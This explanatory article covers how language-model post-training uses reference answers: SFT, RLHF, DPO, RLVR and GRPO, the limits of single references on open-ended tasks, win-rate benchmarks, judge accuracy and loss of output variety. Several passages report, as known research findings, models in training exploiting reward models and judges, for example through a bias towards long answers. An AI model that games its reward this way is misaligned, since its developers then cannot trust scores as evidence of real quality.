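# Using reference answers to train language models on open-ended tasks

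## Reference answers and how post-training uses them

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Post-training is all the training that follows. It aims to make the model useful and well behaved. Much of it relies on reference answers, which people or stronger models write in response to prompts and which developers treat as examples of good answers.

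For the prompt "What is 17 times 24?", the reference answer is "408". A model might reply that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A short program can extract the last number from that reply and check whether it matches the reference. The wording of the reply doesn't matter, because every right answer comes to the same number.

Now take "Write a poem about leaving home", with this reference:

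> The kettle cooled. I shut the door
> and took the long way to the train,
> my mother's coat across my arm
> in case the north was cold with rain.

A program can test whether a new poem is identical to the reference poem, count the words they share, or check that both have four lines. These checks don't show whether the new poem is good, because many good poems on the subject look nothing like the reference.

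The multiplication is a checkable task because a program can use the reference or a test to check whether an answer is right. The poem is an open-ended task, with many acceptable answers and no program that can recognise them all. Some requests mix the two. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, includes instructions such as to write exactly three paragraphs. A program can count the paragraphs without a reference, but it can't check whether they are well written.

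Open-ended requests make up a large share of what people ask language models to do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors sorted customers' prompts by type and put 45.6% under text generation and 11.2% under brainstorming, compared with about 18% under classification and question answering together. The mix has probably shifted since 2022.

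### Where references come from and what they cost

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write reference answers, which the team called "demonstrations". The resulting training set had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations.

Writing reference answers has since become an industry. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints a recruiting email from the data company Mercor that offers work writing "prompts and reference answers" for AI labs. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), an article in Chinese, follows an unemployed writer who saw copywriting advertised at $45 an hour and up, and later took a job with Mercor. Several hundred people on her project were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several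 hours. Specialists can earn far more, though rates vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, which tracks job advertisements, shows hourly rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranging from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

Prices per answer are harder to find. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 per human-labeled item. On that assumption, the 600 annotations used to train one database-query model cost about $60,000, while the computing cost $360. The $100 is a guess, but several hours of work at $45 an hour would cost a similar amount.

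Developers can also reuse answers that others have collected. Lambert and colleagues drew on one dataset written by paid experts, another written by volunteers, and a large set of real users' conversations with GPT-4. They generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it. If a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, they generated a new one with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reuse still takes work, as they had to trace the licences of merged datasets. They also left out one popular collection of chatbot conversations because the users who shared them had never agreed to their use in training.

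Stronger models are by far the cheapest source of reference answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, to write references for 60,000 prompts for about $40, less than a tenth of a cent per answer. Even at one dollar per answer, people would have cost 1,500 times as much. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used a dataset of 100,000 open-ended prompts whose responses all came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to keep quality consistent. However, such references carry over the errors and habits of the model that wrote them.

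### Copying the reference

Current recipes typically combine three kinds of training, according to *WildTrace* (2026): supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the most literal use of a reference. It needs only prompts paired with reference answers. The model receives the prompt and the opening of the reference, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the reference. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reference answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the loss to minimise is

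$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

The sum usually includes only the tokens of the reference, with the prompt as context, so every word and comma in the reference counts. For the poem above, SFT makes the model more likely to write "kettle" after an opening "The".

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, classes SFT as "off-policy" because the training text comes from outside and not from the current model. During training, the model always continues good text written by someone else, but in use it continues its own. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that errors can compound as a result, because an early mistake leaves the model continuing text unlike anything it trained on.

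### Scoring answers without the reference

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing. The model produces rollouts, each consisting of one answer to a prompt and any reasoning that precedes it. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward rollouts more probable. The source of the reward matters most for the use of references.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a model that developers train on preference data to give an answer a score. The data consist of answers that people have compared. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, on 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs of a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and trained the reward model $r$ to minimise

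$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the implied chance that a contractor prefers it is about 73%. The reward model then scored rollouts on 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels at all.

The reward model takes a prompt and an answer, but no reference. Ouyang and colleagues did use the contractors' demonstrations to adjust the scores, adding the same constant to every score so that the demonstrations averaged zero. This doesn't change how answers compare with each other, so it added no information about what a good reply to a given prompt looks like.

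A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a model in training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In place of the reward alone, they maximise the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

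Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more probable than it was under the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty, which is to keep the model's answers varied when it might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring one.

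Research papers nearly always call this frozen copy the "reference model" or "reference policy" and write it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it has nothing to do with reference answers. Jiang and colleagues use both terms close together in their equations, with "reference model" for the frozen copy and "reference answer" for a piece of text. The term "starting model" avoids the confusion, although the copy can change during training. A multi-round version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, replaces the copy with the current model at the start of each round. Some methods use no copy, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which omits the KL penalty.

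Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF, but with no separate reward model and no new rollouts during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from the KL-penalised objective above and worked out which model would maximise it for a given reward. Turned around, their result expresses the reward through the model: it equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The log-ratios can therefore go straight into the reward model's loss. With $\rho(y)$ for the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the starting model, the loss is

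$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

again averaged over the pairs. If training begins from the starting model itself, both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly pull hardest on it. DPO needs a stock of such pairs. Lambert and colleagues assembled 354,192 of them, many by comparing their own SFT model's answers with those of other models. No reference answer appears in the loss, though the person or judge model that picked the better answer may have had one to hand.

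### Checking answers against the reference

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from Lambert and colleagues. They kept the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and put a program where the reward model had been:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10. The method needs prompts that come with either a reference answer or a test. About half of their 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. For the grade-school problems among them, the program extracted the last number in the rollout and compared it with the reference, as in the multiplication example. The other half were instructions with a countable constraint, and a small test checked whether the rollout met it, without a reference.

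A reference for RLVR can be just a final answer, such as "408", which the model may reach by any method. SFT would need a full reply for the model to imitate.

Many RLVR systems turn these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy prompt nearly every rollout earns it. PPO, the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

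$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result is the advantage of rollout $i$, which applies to every token in that rollout. Training makes tokens more probable if their rollout has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual pairing with RLVR, in which $r_i$ is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not. Suppose a model tries "What is 17 times 24?" eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the reward signal.

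Because each advantage comes entirely from comparison with the other rollouts, GRPO tends to need many rollouts per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The rewards can come from any source, so GRPO involves a reference answer only if the reward does. *DeepSeekMath* mostly took its rewards from a trained reward model.

Shi and colleagues see this as a key difference between the two families of methods. RLVR checks a model's output against a known good solution, while the reward models and judges in RLHF typically score it without a reference. A developer with both of the opening prompts would use "408" at every stage but would use the poem only for SFT. After that, a reward model would score new poems using its general estimate of what people prefer.

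Shi and colleagues regard that as a missed opportunity, because good references may be available for tasks where preference labels are expensive or don't exist. Jiang and colleagues also object that reward models often rely on superficial features of an answer, which a model in training can then exploit for reward.

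## Why one good answer says less about an open-ended task

Every prompt has a set of acceptable answers, meaning all the replies a competent reader would accept as good. In the multiplication example, the reference "408" identifies the whole set. The reference poem about leaving home is one member of a very large set, and a developer who has only that poem knows little about the rest.

An open-ended task can have many good answers and still have clearly bad ones. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single story prompt can inspire countless valid stories, yet psychologists have long found that expert readers largely agree when they rank stories and poems. These readers can reject a bad poem without seeing the reference answer, but a program has no general way to do so.

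*What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes acceptable answers that differ in what they convey from those that differ only in wording. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical test: two answers really differ if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, a poem about an empty bedroom really differs from one about a train journey, but a story retold with new names for its characters does not really differ from the original. The test sorts acceptable answers into groups, each of which we can call an "approach".

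### Three faults of a single reference

**Good answers score lower when they differ from the reference.** *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply proposes something active instead, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are reasonable, but they have no words in common, so the model's reply scores zero on BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference. SFT has a milder form of this problem. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of the reference leaves less for all other answers.

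**Poor answers that resemble the reference gain marks.** "The kettle cooled. I shut the train and took my mother's door" uses only words from the reference poem and makes no sense. Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't fully solve this. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, someone on Twitter says they have never felt sadder, and the reference reply offers to listen. A proposed reply, "i'm just so happy for you", scored well on measures that compare word meanings, but human raters marked it down. The researchers suspect those measures rate "happy" and "welcome" as close in meaning.

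**Nothing in the reference shows which of its features matter.** The poem has four lines, a rhyme, a train and a coat. A good poem on the subject needs none of these, though it probably needs some detail as concrete as the coat. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which studies AI-generated pictures of people trying on clothes, reports that when developers derive criteria from one reference for an open-ended task, the criteria are either too generic or so specific that they penalise equally valid alternatives. Jiang and colleagues had a language model pick out the keywords an answer should contain, and these made up about 15% of the reference on average, but SFT gives each of the remaining words the same weight as a keyword.

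### How much of the set a few references cover

Suppose a prompt has ten equally good and equally common approaches, and a reward goes only to answers that take the same approach as the reference. One reference then misses 90% of good answers. More references help, but some will repeat an approach that is already covered. The chance that $n$ independent references all miss a particular approach is $0.9^n$, so the share of approaches they cover is, on average,

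$$1 - 0.9^n$$

Five references cover about 41%, and it takes 22 to reach 90%.

The formula assumes that references are independent draws from all ten approaches. A writer who deliberately produces five different answers does better, covering half of the approaches. Five answers from language models may cover far fewer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Five responses drawn at random from that pool have about a one in three chance of all featuring a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case, but it matters because model-written references are so cheap.

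### What matching does to variety

Besides missing good answers, a reward for matching gives a model a reason to stop producing some of them. Suppose poems about leaving home take three equally good approaches: the journey, the empty bedroom and the farewell. Across many similar prompts, 40% of references describe the journey, 30% the bedroom and 30% the farewell. The model doesn't know which approach the reference for a new prompt will take. It chooses the three with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, and earns a reward of 1 for a match. Its average reward is

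$$0.4\,q_1 + 0.3\,q_2 + 0.3\,q_3$$

The reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving one percentage point from the bedroom to the journey always adds 0.001, however much has already moved. The model therefore gets the most reward by writing about the journey every time, even though the journey is only modestly more popular among reference writers and readers would like the other poems just as much.

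SFT maximises the average log-likelihood instead:

$$0.4 \log q_1 + 0.3 \log q_2 + 0.3 \log q_3$$

Moving a little probability from the bedroom to the journey now brings a gain at a rate of $0.4/q_1$ and a loss at a rate of $0.3/q_2$. The gain shrinks as $q_1$ grows, and the loss rises as $q_2$ falls. They balance when $q_1$ and $q_2$ are in the ratio 4 to 3. The same argument applies to the farewell, so the best choice is to copy the shares exactly.

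| Probabilities for journey, bedroom, farewell | Average reward for matching | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38 | −1.47 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.34 | −1.09 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that maximising likelihood inherently pushes a model towards a single response for each prompt. This is true if each prompt has one reference and the model trains on it long enough to memorise it. A model that can't memorise every pair achieves a higher likelihood by spreading its probability across responses in the proportions it has seen on similar prompts, which is the case in the derivation above.

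Several references per prompt don't remove the incentive to narrow. If the model earned the reward for matching any of five independent references, the journey would succeed 92% of the time and each of the others 83%, so always choosing the journey would still earn the highest average reward. The KL penalty limits narrowing more. If the starting model already copies the shares $p_k$, the penalised objective is highest when the probabilities are proportional to $p_k e^{p_k/\beta}$. With one reference per prompt, the journey then rises from 40% to 64% at a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, and to 99% at a $\beta$ of 0.02.

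Current models repeat themselves in a way that suggests amplification. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", occur in 88.3% of them. The words appear in preference data that all the developers probably used, but stories of this type are rare in post-training data as a whole, so a model that reproduced the proportions in that data would rarely write them. The researchers attribute the repetition to small datasets combined with powerful alignment algorithms. Those algorithms learn from preferences, so this is evidence about maximising rewards in general rather than matching references in particular.

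### Proofs, summaries, medical advice and jokes

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a reference. A theorem can have many proofs, some of them hundreds of lines long, and a reference proof is only one of them. But if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify any correct proof by checking each step, without consulting the reference.

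Factual prompts can also have many correct answers, so knowing whether a prompt is factual or creative doesn't tell us whether one reference answer is enough. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts asks for the name of a Fields Medal winner, and eight people gave seven different names. Checking replies against a single name would reject nearly every correct one, but a complete list of winners easily fixes this.

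A summary is more constrained than a poem. It has to agree with the source and include the main point, and a reference is good evidence of what that point is. The reference is weaker evidence of which lesser details to include, and almost no evidence of the best order or wording.

Some parts of a medical answer are fixed and others are open. A safe dose is a fact, but there are several good ways to explain it and often more than one reasonable treatment. Comparing an answer with a reference can produce the wrong grade even on the factual part. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two hand-picked cases involving the same judge model. In one, the judge gave 0 to an adequate answer about leiomyoma, a benign tumour, because it lacked secondary details such as where the tumours usually occur. In the other, it gave full marks to an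 answer that, according to the researchers, had only one of the four conditions in the reference.

With a joke, hardly anything is fixed. An exact copy of the reference can even fail, if the listener has heard it before.

Checkable and open-ended tasks differ by degree, and prompts within a single type of task also vary in how open-ended they are. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) observe that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer replies than "What did you do yesterday?" They suggest collecting more references for prompts like the second.

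### Early evidence from dialogue and translation

Researchers faced this problem long before they trained large language models with reinforcement learning. In the 2010s, chatbot developers borrowed BLEU and similar measures from translation and compared each chatbot reply with the single reply a person had given. Liu and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed with human opinion. Volunteers rated five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale of 1 to 5.

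On Twitter, the best measure was BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 means none. On Ubuntu, no measure had a statistically significant correlation. The raters were consistent with each other. When the researchers split them at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. Replies close in length to the reference also got much higher BLEU scores than others, though human raters liked both about equally. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 replies from each source, but the gap between the measures and the raters is too wide to be due to chance.

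Gupta and colleagues then tested whether more references would help. They paid crowd workers to write four more replies at each point in 1,000 everyday conversations, and scored a model's reply against whichever reference was closest. When a diner in one conversation asked for the check, a model replied "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you", and people gave this reply top marks. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?", and 0.33 against the larger set, which included "i'll be right back with it".

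Across 500 replies, extra references raised BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings from 0.03 to 0.21. They also corrected the ranking of replies written by people, which scored below those of three of the four models tested when there was one reference but scored highest when there were several, at 0.16 against 0.11 for the best model.

The benefit rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. That is probably too optimistic, because eight independent references would cover, on average, only 57% of ten equally common approaches. A correlation of 0.21 is also still weak, so the benefit may have levelled off because of the limits of counting shared words. BLEU has since proved useful as a training reward on writing prompts, which these results gave little reason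 to expect.

Translation is more constrained, because the source text determines what to say. The evidence on extra references is mixed. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared Czech translations of English news from sources of differing quality. Adding references improved every measure, and most of the gain came from the first seven. But the most expensive translations, by academic specialists, made worse references than ordinary professional work, because the specialists had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which left fewer words and phrases for a machine translation to match.

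Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found no benefit from giving BLEU several references when the translations under test were already good. They found that typical references tend to share the same stilted style, and that references paraphrased by linguists worked better. Automatic paraphrases are easier to produce, but *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) reports only small and inconsistent gains from them. Extra references seem to help most when they differ in the ways that good answers differ. In training, Jiang and colleagues got consistently better results from three references per prompt than from one.

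### How far good human answers differ

The number of references a prompt needs depends on how much good answers to it vary. Researchers have measured this variation by giving many people the same prompt. Giulianelli and colleagues compared human answers in four tasks. Translations and simplified sentences varied least, because both tasks require keeping the original content. Stories varied much more in wording and meaning, but little in grammar. Replies in everyday conversation varied most. The order of the last two may be due to how the answers were collected, because some people wrote several replies to the same conversation, while the storytellers posted on Reddit and could read each other's work.

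Zhang and colleagues wrote their own answers to 100 prompts, eight per prompt. The eight writers named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023, and gave eight different names for a grey filly. If a prompt had exactly ten equally likely approaches, eight people would all choose differently less than 2% of the time, so prompts like these probably have more than ten. These two prompts are published examples and may not be typical. On the other hand, all eight writers belonged to the same institution, and the researchers expect a broader group to differ more.

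Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, used larger groups. They collected 87 very short stories, 659 slogans for a new phone and 3,047 unusual uses for everyday objects, all by people working without AI. They gave the same tasks to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and texts with unrelated numerical representations score 0.5.

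| Task | Human answers | Answers from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.69 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Phone slogans | 0.60 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Uses for objects | 0.60 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

Of the 659 human slogans, 650 were unique. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports the same contrast for stories written to Reddit prompts, where human stories are consistently less similar to each other than model-written ones.

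Similarity scores can exaggerate how often answers share an idea, because the answers all respond to the same prompt. Among pairs of model responses that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8, which an earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. When Azad and Baten grouped the object uses by underlying idea, the models were still less varied than people, but the gap was much smaller.

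Model-written references don't have to be so alike. Azad and Baten also told the models to write as people with 32 different personality profiles. This increased variety in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The variety of GPT-5.4's slogans rose from 18% to 93% of the human level. They didn't measure whether the slogans were still as good, which a developer would need to know before using them as references.

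## How improvement on creative and open-ended tasks is measured

The most common measure of progress on open-ended tasks, such as writing poems or giving advice, is the win rate, because researchers can't count right answers as they can on checkable tasks. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a comparison answer.

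### Win rates and the benchmarks behind them

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early chatbot. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, writes the opposing answers and also acts as the judge. For each instruction $x$ it gives a probability $f(x)$ that the trained model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average:

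$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x f(x)$$

Response length can change this figure substantially. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers, compared with 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(s + \phi \tanh(\Delta) + \psi \gamma_x\big)$$

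Here $s$ is the model's strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta$ is the standardised difference in length, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Some sensitivity to length remains. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

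*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A judge model, typically GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench instead has a judge score answers in two-turn conversations, and WildBench takes its tasks from real users and gives the judge a checklist for each one.

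These benchmarks differ in how well they distinguish between models. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues could confidently separate 87.4% of pairs with Arena-Hard and 83.2% with length-controlled AlpacaEval, but only 22.6% with MT-Bench, so a small gain on MT-Bench is weak evidence of improvement. The choice of prompts alone can still shift a win rate near 50% by about 3.5 points either way on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, and by about 4.4 points on Arena-Hard, which has 500.

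A win rate is also hard to interpret unless you know the opponent. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues trained models for creative writing and tested them on their own benchmark, WriteEval. One model won 11.56% of comparisons with reference answers that experts had picked as the best from six leading models. In a separate test, experts preferred the method to conventional reward strategies 72.75% of the time.

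### How much of the benchmarks is creative

Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, and very little of it is creative. GPT-4 Turbo checked each candidate prompt for seven qualities, including creativity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy, and Li and colleagues discarded any prompt with fewer than six. "Write a poem about leaving home" would probably fail because it needs creativity but little domain knowledge or technical accuracy.

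In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from users' conversations with GPT-4, and 58% of them asked for creative content. AlpacaEval is broader than Arena-Hard, but its overall score combines every kind of request, so it could rise because technical explanations improved even if stories did not. Writing is one of eight categories in MT-Bench.

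### How well judges agree with readers

Judges can favour whichever answer they see first, so researchers usually run each comparison in both orders. If a judge always picks the first answer, each model then wins once per prompt, for a win rate of 50%. Swapping the order keeps the bias from helping either model, but such a judge's choices still provide no information about which answer is better.

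For creative writing, the best evidence on how often model judges agree with human readers comes from LitBench, a set of 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories in which one story got clearly more upvotes than the other. Fein and colleagues found that the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Small open models scored 56% to 60%. Reward models trained on similar story pairs reached 78%, but agreement fell to 72% when a model wrote out its reasoning first. The general-purpose judges date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

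A judge that makes random errors pulls win rates towards 50%. If readers would prefer a model's stories 60% of the time, a judge with 73% accuracy would report

$$0.73 \times 0.60 + 0.27 \times 0.40 = 54.6\%$$

Errors in the same direction are more harmful than random ones, because a model can learn to exploit them during training. People can introduce such errors too. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story was the more popular one in 65% of pairs.

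Agreement was much lower on stories written by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked them with one of their trained reward models. When 46 crowd workers compared the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories, they chose the highest-ranked one only 56.4% of the time. This is worrying for training, where a reward model also has to compare model-written answers to the same prompt.

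Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models and judges tracked average ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Part of this is unavoidable, since a correlation tends to shrink when the items differ less. Human preference is also a limited measure when raters disagree, because an average rating can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of readers love and half dislike. Dubois and colleagues say that Chatbot Arena's voters may also focus on surface features and miss factual errors.

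### When the references, opponent and judge are alike

Language models often supply both the opposing answers and the judgments.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the opposing answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| WriteEval | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |

If the reference answers used in training come from a model similar to the judge, the trained model may score higher simply because it now writes more like the judge. Arena-Hard makes this especially likely because its judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers, which gives an advantage to an answer close to that solution.

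Taking references from another company's model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shi and colleagues trained on references from DeepSeek-V3 and tested on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use OpenAI models as judges. But in *Artificial Hivemind*, DeepSeek-V3's responses had an average similarity of 0.81 to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, close to the top of the range for pairs of different models.

Resembling a strong model is still partly a real improvement, because people like strong models' answers. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and that of Chatbot Arena's human voters. Li and colleagues put the correlation at 0.92 among 20 leading models. However, a measure that works across existing models can stop working once developers train models to score well on it. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the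 models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had exploited the judge's bias towards long answers.

Comparing two methods trained on the same references removes some of the problem, since both models could learn the same style, but some remains if one method directly rewards closeness to the reference. Human readers are a better check, though many training studies use only automatic judges. The researchers who used BLEU as a reward also ran a human evaluation.

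### Measures that use held-out references

Developers can also keep some references out of training and test how well the model predicts them. The usual measure is perplexity. For a reference with $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

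Perplexity can reveal a loss of variety because it uses the same log-likelihoods as SFT. In the earlier example, where 40% of reference poems describe the journey, a model that matches the references' mix of approaches has the lowest perplexity, and one that always chooses the journey has infinite perplexity.

Perplexity, like the SFT loss, doesn't test the model's own writing, so a model with a low score can still write stories that become incoherent after a page. It also penalises a model for adopting a different style that readers like just as much.

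Another option is to show an evaluator a reference and a model's answer and ask which is the reference. If the evaluator is wrong half the time, they can't tell the two apart. This test measures resemblance, so an answer that is noticeably better than the reference can fail. A careless evaluator will also make a poor model look good.

This test can detect repetition only if the evaluator knows the model's habits. Suppose the model always writes about the journey, equally well each time. An evaluator who has learned this will identify the reference whenever it takes another approach, which is 60% of the time, and guess otherwise. They will then mistake the model's answer for the reference in only 20% of cases. An evaluator who sees a single pair can't notice the habit and could be wrong 50% of the time. One reason to keep updating a judge during training is that a model can collapse onto a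 few answers that a frozen judge accepts.

### Variety across answers

Win rates also don't capture repetition across a model's answers, because the judge sees only one answer from each model at a time. A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, but a judge reading one of them has no reason to mark the story down for the lighthouse.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured both quality and variety in Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from each stage of training. Post-trained versions beat the original model on more than 97% of story prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, but the effective number of different stories in a sample of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no reward for creative writing, kept almost all the variety but won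 only about half of its comparisons.

Different measures of diversity can give opposite results. In one line of post-trained models, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on these prompts, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The source of the reference answers seems to matter as well. Across 15 tasks, SFT on answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the original variety in meaning. A second line of models, trained on answers from a broader set of sources, had 38% less variety than the original after SFT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the second line started from the first and regained some of the variety the first had lost.

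*Artificial Hivemind* brought wide attention to the similarity of responses from different models, as well as from the same model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

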